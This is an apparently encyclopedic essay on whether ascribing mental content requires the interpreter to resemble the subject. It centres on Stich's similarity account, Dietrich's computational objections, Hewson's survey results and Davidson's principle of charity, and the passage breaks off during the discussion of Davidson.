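# Whether an Interpreter Must Resemble the System Whose Mental Content It Ascribes

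## The question and the terms it uses

People use similar words to describe what goes on inside minds and machines. A speaker reports that her friend believes it is raining, and an engineer reports that a register, a small store in a computer's processor, holds the number 7. Each picks out an internal state and says what it represents. Philosophers call this ascribing content, and they disagree about what it requires of the person who does it.

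The speaker and her friend have the same kind of brain, share thousands of ordinary beliefs about clouds and umbrellas, and know what it is like to get wet. The engineer has almost nothing in common with the register. If ascribing content depends on resemblance, the engineer is either speaking loosely or doing something quite different from what the speaker does. If it does not, the speaker's resemblance to her friend is helpful, but she could in principle ascribe content without it.

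### Content and the people who ascribe it

The content of a state is what the state represents. The friend's state represents that it is raining, and the register's represents the number 7. The interpreter is whoever ascribes the content, and the subject is the person, animal or machine to which she ascribes it. In an ascription such as "my friend believes that it is raining", the words after "believes that" are the content sentence. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Stich's *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* (1983), a chapter of his book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires.

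Content sentences have some odd logical properties, which Stich sets out in the same chapter. If Maggie believes that there are no pandas in Tibet, her belief is true exactly when the sentence "There are no pandas in Tibet" is true. But an interpreter cannot tell who believes a content sentence from whether it is true. Los Angeles is east of Reno, and it does not follow that any given person thinks so. The interpreter also cannot freely swap one description of a thing for another. Suppose that Bart is the president of Yale. David may believe that Bart is a spy without believing that the president of Yale is a spy, because he may not know that Bart has the job. (Some philosophers think that "believes" also has a looser sense that allows the swap, but Stich does not.) An interpreter who knows whom David suspects, and of what, therefore still has to find a sentence that fits the way David thinks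 about them.

The engineer also has to choose how to interpret a byte. The byte 00000111 is the number 7 in ordinary binary notation, but in ASCII, a standard code for text, it is a control character that once rang the bell on a teleprinter. An engineer who reads it as 7 is relying on what the rest of the machine does with it.

A further question is whether the friend's belief and the register's number have content in the same sense. Even when discussing only belief, Devin Curry's dissertation *How Beliefs Are Like Colors* distinguishes the attitudes that people attribute to one another and to their cats in ordinary life from the states that some cognitive scientists posit.

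### Three questions about ascription

Writers on this subject often shift between three questions, and the shift is easy to miss. The first is how people in fact ascribe content, the second is what an interpreter must be like to ascribe it correctly, and the third is what makes an ascription true.

Checking banknotes is a parallel case. A shopkeeper recognises a genuine note by its feel, while a sorting machine uses an ultraviolet lamp. The note is genuine because the central bank issued it, not because of how it feels or glows. Someone who studied only shopkeepers would learn a lot about how people check money, but might wrongly conclude that checking it requires touch.

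How people ascribe content is fundamentally a question for psychology. In *Interpretation psychologized* (1989), Alvin Goldman asks how untrained interpreters arrive at judgments about other people's attitudes, and complains that philosophers who addressed the question had not been psychological enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes the main rival answers. One is that people apply a largely tacit theory, a set of rough laws connecting perception, belief, desire and action. The other is that they simulate, running their own mental processes on pretend inputs. Stich starts from the everyday concept of belief. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, a later chapter of the 1983 book, he argues that reporting a belief means comparing the subject's state with one the reporter might be in.

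The question of what an interpreter must be like covers both what she has to know and what she has to share with the subject. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* recounts that in 1973 Donald Davidson asked about the first: what could an observer know that would enable her to interpret a speaker when she starts with no knowledge of his language or attitudes? An interpreter can have the knowledge she needs without sharing the subject's perceptual abilities. The same paper describes imaginary creatures who are as much like human beings as possible, except that they have the eyes of bees and see ultraviolet, which humans cannot. A human interpreter who knows some optics could still say that one of these creatures sees an ultraviolet patch, and it would be strange to disqualify her because she cannot see it herself.

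In 1974 David Lewis changed the question to how the physical facts about a subject determine what the subject believes and means, whether or not anybody can find out. On some answers, a subject believes whatever an ideal ascriber, who knows all the relevant facts, would ascribe. *Interpretivism and "Canonical" Ascriptions* discusses a proposal of this kind, which the philosopher Bruno Mölder rejects. Nobody is an ideal ascriber, so even if the proposal were right, it would still be an open question what a working psychologist needs to have in common with her patients.

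The confusion arises because the same words can express two very different claims. For example, N. L. Wilson proposed a much-discussed rule that a name refers to whichever individual makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. Henry Jackman points out that this can look like advice on guessing what a speaker's names refer to, when something else has already determined their reference. Wilson meant the rule as part of an account of what determines that reference.

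The distinction matters for the central dispute on this subject, between Stich and his main opponent, Eric Dietrich. In his reply to Stich, *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology*, Dietrich (1989) accepts that people probably do use something like Stich's comparison in everyday life. But he denies that a scientist has to use it, since on his view the need to explain a system's behaviour is enough to justify ascribing content to it. Evidence about everyday habits will therefore not settle the dispute, though evidence about whether an interpreter can get contents right without the comparison would bear on it.

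New facts about the subject do not always help either. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Stich (1979) argued that philosophers divided over animal belief have enough information about animal psychology but disagree about whether the concept of belief properly applies to animals.

### Four things "resemblance" may mean

The claim that ascribing mental content requires an interpreter to resemble the subject is hard to assess until someone says what kind of resemblance is meant, because similarity depends on context. In Stich's example, whether the USSR is more like Canada or more like Cuba depends on whether the conversation is about climate or politics. An interpreter could resemble a subject in at least four relevant ways: having similar mental machinery, holding similar beliefs, sharing standards of rationality, or possessing the concepts needed to state the content.

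The first term, machinery, means the processes by which a subject perceives, draws inferences and decides how to act. A colour-blind man's visual system does not distinguish red from green as other people's do, but in other respects he may be ordinary, with the usual beliefs about tomatoes and traffic lights, normal reasoning and a knowledge of the word "red". Stich observes that people are generally willing to report the beliefs of colour-blind and even totally blind people in the same words they use for everyone else. They hesitate over the colour-blind man when the conversation turns to telling red from green by sight.

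Sharing beliefs is different from reasoning in the same way. Stich describes Mrs. T, a woman with progressive memory loss who still says that President McKinley was assassinated after losing the related beliefs she once shared with the people around her. On his description, she still draws inferences normally. But as she loses these beliefs, the people around her grow less sure that her words express the belief that McKinley was assassinated.

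People easily mistake a difference in belief for a difference in rationality. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Nuer, a people of the upper Nile, believe that a cucumber used in certain rituals is an ox. Many readers who encounter this report without context suspect that the Nuer mind works differently from their own. Stich compares them to first-year students who learn that Bishop Berkeley thought tables and chairs were made of ideas, and conclude that he was crazy. After a decent course on Berkeley, most of them no longer think so, and a few come to agree with him. Similarly, some readers of a careful account of the Nuer change their minds when they see that someone can reason much as they do from very different premises.

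As an example of a real failure of rationality, Stich cites a man from the clinical literature who insisted, apparently sincerely, that he was both Jesus Christ and a heap of dung. Learning more about the man's other beliefs does not obviously help us make sense of him, because he seems to lack whatever stops most people from accepting blatant contradictions. Two systems can also share standards of reasoning without being built alike. A logician and a theorem-proving program may accept exactly the same inferences, though one runs on neurons and the other on silicon, and though the program has no views about McKinley or tomatoes.

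The last candidate is shared concepts. Dietrich imagines a tribe that has no notion of addition and finds a calculator in the desert. The tribe's theories of the device would differ greatly from an engineer's, since an interpreter who cannot think about addition cannot say that something is adding. The engineer can say it, though shared concepts are about the only one of the four candidates she satisfies. The calculator has nothing like her brain or her stock of beliefs, and it is a stretch to credit it with standards of rationality. Stich imagines the reverse case, in which future scientists hold a theory that nobody alive today could understand. They might have minds of just our kind and reason impeccably, but a present-day interpreter could only repeat their sentences, because she would have none of her own for what they believe.

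The interpreter must have the relevant concepts, but this is a resemblance only if the subject has them too, which is often unclear. When a dog chases a squirrel and then stands barking at the foot of an oak, it is natural to explain the barking by saying that the dog believes the squirrel is up the tree. The interpreter has the concept of a squirrel, but the dog may not. It might behave the same way towards a machine that looked and smelled like a squirrel, and it has little grasp of the difference between living and nonliving things. Similarly, a child who can recite E = mc² may not have the concepts of physics needed to understand it.

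Dietrich says that theorists need not be similar to their subjects in any way. His example of the tribe shows that this cannot mean anyone can interpret anything, because he too requires the interpreter to already have the right concepts. He can consistently reply that having a concept of addition does not make an engineer similar to a calculator. But with that reply, the two sides disagree about less than their slogans suggest, and it matters a good deal which of the four candidates a given argument supports.

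Shared interests may also belong on the list. Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could speak, we could not understand him, and *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* attributes this mainly to lions caring about different things than we do. Noam Chomsky noted that people call what is in the sea "water" but not what is in a teacup, although the sea contains far more that is not H2O. What people care about seems to explain this difference better than chemistry does, so the suggestion has some force even for human speech. The paper sensibly adds that where the lion's interests and the interpreter's diverge, the correct interpretation should follow the lion's. An interpreter may therefore need to know what lions care about, but it is much less obvious that she has to care about it herself.

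### Why cognitive science needed an answer

A computational explanation accounts for what a system can do by stating which function the system computes and by what steps. A function, in the mathematical sense, pairs inputs with outputs, as addition pairs 6 and 1 with 7. Dietrich's example is a computer running the programming language Lisp. The machine receives the expression (+ x 1), looks up the value of x, which is 6, and returns 7. A physicist could describe all of this as a series of physical changes without mentioning a number. A computational explanation interprets certain states of the machine as standing for 6, 1 and 7, and the passage between them as addition. A good explanation also breaks the addition down into smaller operations that the explainer already understands and matches those operations to changes in the machine. Dietrich argues that without such an interpretation nobody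 could say which function the machine was computing. According to Dietrich, most philosophers of the time thought that computers worked only on the form of symbols, regardless of their meaning.

By the 1980s this had become a practical question for psychologists, who had spent more than a decade building computational theories of memory, language, problem solving and vision. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn held that such theories should refer to mental representations, which are internal states with content. Stich concluded that the everyday notion of belief has no place in a mature cognitive science. Part of his reason, as Dietrich reports it, was that comparisons with oneself shift with the context and fail for the people a science of the mind most needs to cover, such as very young children, stroke patients and people with schizophrenia. A psychology that described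 its subjects by their contents would then cover few people who did not resemble psychologists. Dietrich thought that giving up content would do far more damage than Stich supposed. If computational explanation requires content, then a psychology without content must also give up computational explanation, and with it most of the theories psychologists had built.

### Chronology

- 1960: W. V. Quine, *Word and Object*
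- 1973: Donald Davidson, *Radical Interpretation*; Richard Grandy, *Reference, Meaning, and Belief*
- 1974: David Lewis, *Radical Interpretation*
- 1979: Stephen Stich, *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*
- 1982: Stephen Stich, *On the ascription of content*
- 1983: Stephen Stich, *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*
- 1989: Eric Dietrich, *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology*; Alvin Goldman, *Interpretation psychologized*

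## Stich's case that we ascribe content by comparing others with ourselves

The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought that reporting what someone believes is a kind of acting. In *Word and Object* (1960) he describes a reporter who projects herself into the state of mind she imagines the other person to be in, and then says what comes naturally to her in that state. He called this an "essentially dramatic act", and thought that such reports could only be more or less faithful for a given purpose. People do this even for animals. Someone watching a mouse imagines being in its position, and puts a belief or a wish into words that no mouse could use. Quine also noticed that the actor does not generally know how much of her real self to keep in the role.

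Stich quotes this passage in *A Content Theory of Belief* and says his own theory is close to it in spirit. He aims to describe the everyday concept of belief rather than define belief, roughly as one might sketch a flow chart for a programmer who wanted to simulate how people apply the concept. He thinks it is an open question whether the concept refers to anything real, so he wants to know what it involves before asking whether a science could use it.

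### A belief report as a short performance

Stich's theory builds on one he found in Fodor and others, on which a person who believes something has a sentence stored in her brain that interacts with perception, desire and action as beliefs do. On this older theory, an interpreter who says "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury" means that Andrea has a stored sentence with the same content as the one the interpreter would express by saying "Lead floats on mercury." Stich keeps the comparison between Andrea's state and the interpreter's but is less sure about the stored sentences. He assumes only that beliefs are complex internal states whose parts can recur in other beliefs.

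He also thinks that the older theory needs repair. Fodor held that a sentence expresses whichever of the interpreter's beliefs causes her to utter it in a "linguistically regular" way. Stich suspects that "regular" here just means sincere, and it is hard to say what a sincere assertion is except that the right belief causes it, which would make the explanation circular. There are also too few sincere assertions to cover all the beliefs we can ascribe. Probably nobody has ever sincerely asserted that Buckingham Palace is full of pickles, yet it makes sense to say that somebody believes it.

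Stich's repair relies on what he calls a typical causal history. Most assertions are sincere, and he thinks people ordinarily assume that much the same kind of psychological process lies behind all the sincere ones. He sees a sign of this assumption in the fact that a reliable lie detector strikes people as possible. Several beliefs may contribute to one assertion. A speaker may say that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta because she believes it and because she believes that somebody has just asked. On another occasion she may say it to correct someone who has named Abidjan. The belief about Ouagadougou is central both times, while the other beliefs vary. The interpreter only has to pick out the belief that would play this central role if she asserted something about pickles. She need not actually make the assertion.

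Ambiguity is a further problem. In Stich's example, two people see their acquaintance Charlie pacing in front of a building, and one explains, "He believes his girl friend has gone to the bank." "Bank" can also mean the edge of a river, and "his girl friend" could refer to many different women. If the report related Charlie to the sentence in general, it should be just as ambiguous, but the listener understands it at once.

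Stich solves this with an idea from Davidson, who suggested that the word "that" in a report of speech is a pointing word, as it is when a speaker says "The sergeant went like that" and sweeps an open palm through the air. The speaker has depicted a wave if the palm stops in mid-air, or a slap if it stops beside somebody's cheek. Similarly, the setting in which the interpreter utters her content sentence determines which bank and which woman she means.

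An interpreter who reports Andrea's belief claims that Andrea has a belief and performs a short skit to show which one. The script of the skit is the content sentence, which the interpreter utters without asserting it. She is claiming that Andrea is in a state with the same content as the state that would be centrally responsible for this utterance if the interpreter were making it in earnest.

### From the same content to similar content

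That formula still contains the phrase "the same content". Stich once hoped to define this phrase by finding necessary and sufficient conditions, but he came to think there are none.

Stich's main reason is the case of Mrs. T, a real woman his family employed when he was a child, although he idealises her history so that she loses only her memory. *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, the preceding chapter of his 1983 book, reconstructs a conversation from some weeks before her death. She still says that McKinley was assassinated, but she does not know whether he is alive or dead, what an assassination is, or whether she has died. Nearly everyone Stich asked agreed that she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. She clearly had believed it as a young woman, and there was no point at which she stopped. Her state gradually became less like the one other people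 express with those words.

Judgments about what one person believes can also change with the conversation. In one example, television producers are choosing questions for a quiz show on which a little girl called Alice will appear, and they do not want her to win the grand prize. One suggests asking about Einstein's equation, and another, who has interviewed her, protests that she knows that E = mc². This sounds natural, but if Alice instead had to use the equation to solve a physics problem, most people would deny that she believes it.

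Gradual change and sensitivity to context are both typical of similarity judgments. Stich therefore replaces sameness of content with similarity, and context determines which similarities count and how much. Dietrich later called ascribing content in this way the similarity strategy. Stich finds some encouragement in psychological research on concepts. People are quicker to judge that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is, and they rate robins as more typical birds, which suggests that they classify things by comparing them with a typical example or a list of features. He admits that none of these results bears directly on belief reports.

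Stich has no detailed proposal about how context sets the weights, and leaves that problem to the programmers. This gap is larger than he suggests, because if context can raise or lower the importance of any feature, the theory can accommodate almost any judgment after the fact. When the context stays fixed, however, the theory firmly predicts that people will become less willing to use their own words to describe a subject's belief as the subject becomes less like them.

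### Three kinds of similarity

Stich sorts the features that people compare into three kinds. Two beliefs are similar in causal pattern if they would interact similarly with stimuli, other mental states and behaviour. They have what Stich calls "ideological similarity" if the two believers hold many of the same related beliefs. They are similar in reference if the words the believers would use to express them refer to the same things. Causal pattern is the most basic, because people compare two states in other ways only if the states' causal patterns are at least roughly alike.

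Stich tests the importance of causal pattern by imagining nine men, Dave1 to Dave9, who each suffer a sudden breakdown in their ability to draw inferences. The breakdowns get worse along the series, but none of the men loses any stored beliefs. Dave1 can no longer chain conditionals together. He accepts that if his wife works late she will not feed the dog, and that if she does not feed the dog he must, but he does not conclude that he must feed the dog if she works late. Dave8, whose breakdown is much worse, still affirms that if it is raining he should take his umbrella, and he believes that it is raining, but he does not conclude that he should take his umbrella. Stich is strongly inclined to say that Dave8 no longer believes the conditional.

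Smaller differences in inference seem not to affect which beliefs we ascribe. In one version of the selection task devised by the psychologists Wason and Johnson-Laird, people see four half-covered cards and must say which covers to remove to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right. Most people answer wrongly, and some vigorously defend their mistake. Nobody concludes that those who answered wrongly had different beliefs about what the experimenter was asking.

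The case of Peter, a colour-blind man, shows how context affects which beliefs we ascribe. While working in a shop, Peter puts a bright green Christmas ball into the box for red ones. A colleague tells him that he cannot really believe the ball is red, which seems fair. Later Peter becomes a night watchman at a chemical factory, with instructions to throw the red lever if the alarm sounds. When it does, a pile of papers is covering the red lever, and Peter throws a large green one, with disastrous results. Asked why he threw it, most people would readily say that he believed the lever was red. His colour vision has not changed, but we are now explaining his action, and his belief led to it just as anyone's belief that a lever was red would have done.

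Stich uses the same device to reverse the verdict on Mrs. T. In *A Content Theory of Belief* he supposes that somebody shows her Mr. T wired to a chair and screaming, apparently from electric shocks. She can stop them by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated, or a green button if he was not. Mrs. T rushes to the red button, and Stich finds it almost impossible to avoid saying that she does so because she believes McKinley was assassinated. On his theory, the story draws attention to her inferences, which are normal, and away from the beliefs she has lost.

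The two-button case is less decisive than Stich suggests. Someone could say that Mrs. T remembers that the sentence "McKinley was assassinated" is true but no longer knows what it means. A person can know that a sentence is true even if it is in a language she does not speak, and such knowledge would be enough to make Mrs. T choose the red button. This description fits both her conversation and her choice, so we don't need to judge them by different standards.

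Surrounding beliefs can also matter separately for each concept in a belief. Suppose Boris and Marie both say that abstract art is bourgeois. If they agree about what is bourgeois but have very different ideas of abstract art, whether they share a belief depends on whether the conversation is about abstract art or about what is bourgeois.

To illustrate the role of reference, Stich describes two young men with little interest in politics. Tom, a contemporary American, has heard a few facts about Dwight Eisenhower, always under the nickname "Ike". Dick, who lives in Victorian England, has heard a few facts about an invented public figure called Reginald Angell-James, also known as "Ike". By coincidence the facts are the same, so both men say that Ike was some kind of politician who played golf a lot. Their mental states have the same causal pattern and the same surrounding beliefs, but are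 about different people. Most people Stich asked were at first inclined to say that Tom and Dick had different beliefs. Some could "sort of see" why one might disagree, and one noted psychologist did disagree.

Another of Stich's examples shows how much the interpreter's own language can affect a report. He supposes that the English and Americans use the names "chicory" and "endive" for the same two salad vegetables, but that each vegetable's English name is the American name for the other. An Englishman called Robin says that chicory is bitter, meaning the vegetable that Americans call endive. Americans hesitated to report that Robin believes endive is bitter. But when Stich asked which word they would use if they had to report his belief in Chinese, nearly all chose the Chinese word for endive, and after that most were much less reluctant to say it in English. Robin had not changed, but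 reporting his belief in Chinese avoided the conflict between the interpreter's word and the one Robin would use.

The list is open-ended. The philosopher John Haugeland argued that existing computer simulations did not really understand the texts they could answer questions about, because they had no sense of themselves as lasting individuals. Stich thinks Haugeland at least tempts readers to agree by choosing contexts, such as embarrassment and guilt, where this difference from human beings matters.

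### Subjects unlike the interpreter

Stich uses his analysis to explain why a bare report that the Nuer believe a cucumber is an ox makes people suspect that the Nuer mind works differently. To understand the report, a listener has to imagine the speaker asserting in earnest that a cucumber is an ox. The easiest way to do this is to suppose that the speaker has lost his mind, since a sane speaker's other beliefs so obviously rule the claim out. The listener then attributes the same defect to the Nuer. Someone who knows more about Nuer life can instead imagine a speaker who reasons normally from very different beliefs, though this is harder.

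Stich recognises that the interpreter has a problem either way. If she imagines a speaker who cannot detect contradictions, her sentences do not fit his beliefs, just as they do not fit Dave8's. If she imagines a speaker with very different beliefs about cucumbers, oxen and ritual, those surrounding beliefs are too far from hers for her words to fit comfortably. She is therefore inclined to say both that the Nuer believe the cucumber is an ox and that no English sentence states what they believe. Stich accepts that this is close to a contradiction, but he attributes it to the everyday concept of belief rather than to his theory. People developed the concept for dealing with one another, and had little need for it to give consistent answers about people very different from themselves.

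Stich concedes that an interpreter in this position can do what some anthropologists do, which is to label the beliefs with the Nuer's own words and explain at length how they relate to one another and to Nuer practice. An anthropologist who can explain all that has learned a great deal about what the Nuer believe, even though she has found no matching belief of her own. Stich could reply that she still has no content sentence, but it is then less clear how much she lacks.

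Stich also argues that an interpreter's failure to find a content sentence does not show that there is nothing to describe. Davidson had argued that if nobody can translate a group's speech or say what they believe, we have no good reason to think that they have beliefs. Stich responds by imagining a line of people, each with nearly the same beliefs as the next, with the interpreter at one end and someone she cannot understand at the other. The person at the far end may have states that work much as beliefs do, and may deal with the world better than she does. On this view, it would be parochial of the interpreter to treat the limits that resemblance places on her descriptions of people as limits on what they can think.

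Animals differ from human interpreters in all three respects, and the dog chasing a squirrel shows how the lack of language makes reference a problem. Stich cannot tell wallabies from other animals shaped vaguely like kangaroos. People still report that he believes wallabies are marsupials, partly because he uses the word "wallaby" in a community where it has a settled meaning. The dog, Fido, belongs to no such community. Suppose that Fido treats squirrels and various other creatures and machines the same way, and that someone invents the word "furrel" for the whole collection. When Fido chases one of the machines, does he mistakenly believe that it is a squirrel, or correctly believe that it is a furrel? Stich thinks the everyday concept of belief provides no good answer, however much an observer may know about what Fido can tell apart.

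Stich does not conclude that animals lack beliefs. He argues that "Fido believes that the squirrel is up the oak tree" can be true in a conversation about why the dog is barking and false in a conversation about the dog's grasp of zoology, even if both take place at the same moment. His 1979 paper had left open whether animals have beliefs, but he now thought that each side of that debate had considered only one kind of conversation.

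Bertrand Russell's Christmas turkey is harder for Stich's theory to explain. The turkey runs towards its executioner in the belief, well supported by experience, that it is about to be fed. People readily accept this description but hesitate over Dave8, whose powers of inference are probably much closer to normal human ones than a turkey's are. Stich uses the comparison against rival theories based only on causal pattern, but his own theory can explain it only by appealing to context again. In the turkey's story a rough resemblance is enough, but Dave8's story draws attention to exactly the inferences he cannot make.

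### Two objections

Stich holds that belief, like similarity, comes in degrees. He blames grammar for the impression that people either believe that McKinley was assassinated or do not. English has the words "taller" and "bluer", so it is easy to see that height and colour come in degrees. It has no such form for "couch" or "eggbeater", but anyone can imagine a row of objects that starts with a couch and becomes less and less couchlike. The stages of Mrs. T's illness form a similar series.

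Another objection is that similarity is vague, while some belief reports are so precise that changing one word in the content sentence can make a true report false. Stich replies that a claim of similarity can be as precise as its context requires. A visitor strolling through the National Gallery might remark that a Velázquez portrait of Pope Innocent is very similar to Rembrandt's portrait of a Polish nobleman, and his remark would still be true if the nobleman had no earrings. An expert in the gallery's laboratory might say that an excellent forgery is very similar to the Rembrandt, but she would not say so if the forger had left out the earrings.

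Stich suggests that precise belief reports come from contexts like the laboratory, where the subject is usually a compatriot whose language and beliefs are close to the interpreter's, and somebody cares about exactly which words the subject would accept. For a small child or a person from a distant culture, small changes in the content sentence matter much less. If this is right, the objection supports Stich's case, because a report can be precise only when the subject is already much like the person making it.

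### Why Stich wanted a psychology without content

This analysis implies that "believes that it is raining" is a poor term for a science. In *Reply to Egan*, Stich lists the defects he had found in such ascriptions: they are vague, context-dependent, and relative to the observer. He has since agreed that his own position on content in psychology is less than clear. Relativity to the observer is perhaps the most troubling defect. A Nuer psychologist would presumably find the belief about the cucumber easy to report but might have serious trouble reporting Bishop Berkeley's beliefs. If she and an English psychologist both stated their laws in terms of content, the laws would cover different people.

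Psychologists who ascribe content by comparing others with themselves will miss generalisations that hold both of people like themselves and of the subjects least like them, as Aydede explains in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism* (1998). By hypothesis, for example, Mrs. T draws the same inferences as a healthy person from the states she still has. But a psychologist who says that only the healthy person believes that McKinley was assassinated cannot use that description to state a law that covers them both.

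In Stich's alternative, the syntactic theory of the mind, a psychologist classifies mental states only by their potential causal interactions with stimuli at the body's surface, with one another and with bodily movements. She ignores the subject's history, community and surroundings. She then assigns an abstract formula to each type of state, so that causal relations among the states mirror formal relations among the formulas. For example, her theory might include a law that a belief-like state with the formula "if A then B" and another with the formula "A" normally cause a third with the formula "B". The law would apply to someone who believes that he should take his umbrella if it is raining, but she can state it without knowing that "A" has anything to do with rain. Aydede emphasises that the formulas could simply be labels, so Stich does not need to claim that anyone has literal sentences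 in the brain.

Of the three factors in the earlier analysis, Stich keeps causal pattern and discards surrounding beliefs and reference. This should make classification more stable, because much of context's influence came from shifting attention among the three. The change also solves the problem of Mrs. T, whose state keeps its causal powers, and therefore its type, as her other beliefs disappear.

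Dave8's states no longer cause the conclusions that other people's do. A psychologist who classifies states strictly by their causal interactions has to put his in different types from everyone else's, so her laws for other people will not cover him. If she requires only similar interactions, she has to decide how similar is similar enough, which is the problem Stich raised for content. Aydede claims more generally that if Stich's complaints against content are right, the syntactic theory has exactly parallel problems, including vagueness and relativity to the observer. The Dave series suggests that he is right at least about the vagueness.

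Aydede also objects that Stich moves without argument from the way people report beliefs to the nature of beliefs themselves. Even if Stich is right that everyday reports are vague and vary with the reporter, the states they describe might have definite contents that a scientist could identify in some other way. Dietrich offers the best-developed version of this idea, replying that the need to explain a system's behaviour gives the scientist a way to identify those contents.

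### The physical duplicate

Another of Stich's arguments against content does not depend on his account of how people ascribe it. In a 1978 paper, he imagines a technology that can build an atom-for-atom replica of a living human being. He claims that the original and the replica must be psychologically identical, and calls this the principle of autonomy. He holds it because he thinks psychologists should explain what people do only by properties that depend on their current, internal, physical state, and the two share all of those properties.

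*Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (Stich 2011) restates the argument using Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a distant planet on which everybody here has an exact double. Stich believes that Eisenhower played golf. His double says the same words but is talking about a different statesman, on Twin Earth. The two beliefs would therefore be made true by different things, and on the everyday concept, beliefs that differ in this way differ in content. If psychologists may use only properties that duplicates share, and duplicates do not share content, then psychologists may not use it.

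Stich draws the same lesson from an example of Fodor's. Two computer programs, one simulating a chess game and the other the Six Day War, happen by an unlikely accident to be identical once translated into machine code. Someone who knew every step the machine took would still not know whether its symbols stood for bishops or tank divisions. Stich thinks that adding cameras and a robot body would not always help. He imagines a community in which every child wears, from just after birth, a device that alters the colours reaching its eyes, so that a ripe tomato produces a green image. If the details of the story are right, a child who receives the green image will believe that the tomato is red. To know this, an interpreter must know both what is going on inside the child and how the child is connected to the world.

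Stich's duplicate has the same brain structure as Stich, down to the last molecule. Even so, if Stich used his own case as a guide, he would get the duplicate's belief about golf wrong. Even perfect physical resemblance is therefore not enough for ascribing content correctly. But the autonomy argument cannot show that interpreters need to resemble their subjects, because if it succeeds, it excludes content from psychology however the interpreter arrived at it.

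Whether Stich's argument succeeds depends largely on the autonomy principle, which he says he found so obvious that he offered little in its support. Critics have denied that psychologists need to restrict themselves to properties that duplicates share. If Stich and his double each write a letter to the man they call "Eisenhower", their hands move in the same way, but only one of them is writing to Eisenhower. A psychologist who wants to explain why a person wrote to Eisenhower therefore has less reason to accept the principle than one who wants to explain hand movements.

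Other critics challenge the claim that duplicates differ in content under the everyday concept of content. Fodor grants Stich both premises but proposes a technical notion of "narrow content" that duplicates share. Stich answers that psychologists who classified states by narrow content would still be unable to state many of their generalisations.

### Hewson's test of the intuitions

Stich's evidence about the everyday concept of belief consists mostly of his own judgments and those of people he asked. In 1994 Claire Hewson tested some of these judgments on 150 people in *Empirical Evidence Regarding the Folk Psychological Concept of Belief*. Fifteen were psychology undergraduates, and the rest had answered an international call by email.

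Each of them read two stories and said whether the people in each had the same belief or different beliefs. One story was Stich's tale of Tom, Dick and the two men called Ike, either as he wrote it or in a version that emphasised how alike the two Ikes were. The other was about identical twins, Sam and Jim. In one version, Sara, who knows both twins well, sees Jim in a suit for a job interview and mistakes him for Sam, who usually wears one. Sam's cousin Jane sees Sam himself. Both women think, "There goes Sam." In the other version, the woman who sees Sam has never heard of him and has always known Jim as "Sam". Half of the questionnaires also asked readers to imagine that they were scientists classifying beliefs to predict behaviour.

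| Story | Question | Same belief | Different beliefs | Unclear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Ikes, Stich's version | plain | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| Two Ikes, likeness emphasised | plain | 41% | 22% | 37% |
| Twins, both women know Sam | plain | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| Twins, one woman calls Jim "Sam" | plain | 44% | 40% | 16% |
| Two Ikes, Stich's version | predicting behaviour | 39% | 26% | 35% |
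| Two Ikes, likeness emphasised | predicting behaviour | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Twins, both women know Sam | predicting behaviour | 67% | 11% | 22% |
| Twins, one woman calls Jim "Sam" | predicting behaviour | 34% | 32% | 34% |

Stich reported that most people counted Tom's and Dick's beliefs as different. In Hewson's experiment, readers of Stich's version were about evenly divided. "Different" was not the most common answer in any of the eight conditions, and "same" led by a statistically significant margin in three. Hewson concludes that people tend to classify beliefs by what goes on inside the believer, contrary to Stich's claim, and that the everyday concept of belief may therefore have a place in science.

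The even split over the two Ikes weakens Stich's claim that reference clearly separates the two beliefs, and with it the idea that duplicates obviously differ in content on the everyday concept. Such a split is roughly what one might expect if people were weighing several kinds of similarity against one another, but Stich had predicted more than that because he thought the story made reference important enough to settle the matter. Changing the context also had little clear effect. Emphasising the likeness of the two Ikes reduced the number of "different" answers, but not significantly, and mentioning the prediction of behaviour made no significant difference overall.

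The twins are much less of a problem for Stich. When Sara mistakes Jim for Sam, it is natural to say that she has a false belief about Sam, though Hewson treats Sara's and Jane's beliefs as having different referents because different men caused them. On the natural description, both women believe the same thing of the same man, so Stich should expect people to answer "same", as about two-thirds of them did. In the version where one woman has always used the name "Sam" for Jim, the name refers to a different man for each woman, and the share answering "same" fell to 44% with the plain question and 34% with the other question. This was the only manipulation with a significant effect, and the effect was in the direction Stich's account of reference would predict.

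The reasons people gave also lend some support to Stich's account of surrounding beliefs. Many who thought that Tom and Dick had different beliefs pointed out that a Victorian and a modern American would have different ideas about golf. A substantial number said they could not answer without knowing more about what else the two men believed. Hewson did not include Mrs. T or the Daves, however, so Stich's main cases of people unlike the interpreter still rest on his informal questioning and, for Dave8, on his own intuition.

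## Shared rationality and simulation as the required resemblance

Stich compares the subject with the interpreter in several respects at once, and which of them count depends on context. Donald Davidson required a narrower resemblance but was stricter about it. He held that interpreter and subject must share standards of reasoning and many beliefs, and that a creature that falls too far short of this has no thoughts to interpret. Daniel Dennett thought the interpreter could ask what a rational system would believe, without comparing the subject with herself. Simulation theorists put more weight on similarity in mental machinery, because they think the interpreter uses her own mind as a working model of the subject's.

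### Solving for belief and meaning together

In what Davidson called radical interpretation, an interpreter he imagined in 1973 has no dictionary, no translator and no idea what the speaker thinks. Suppose the speaker utters a certain sentence whenever it begins to rain. The interpreter could work out what the sentence meant if she knew he believed it was raining, or what he believed if she knew what the sentence meant. But she knows neither, and he might believe that the gods are weeping and be saying so.

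Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that the interpreter breaks the circle by holding belief constant and solving for meaning. She assumes that most of what the speaker believes is true, as far as she can judge. He is therefore probably right about the weather, which gives her a meaning for his sentence. Davidson later split charity into a principle of correspondence, by which she takes the speaker's beliefs to be largely true, and a principle of coherence, by which she takes him to be largely rational.

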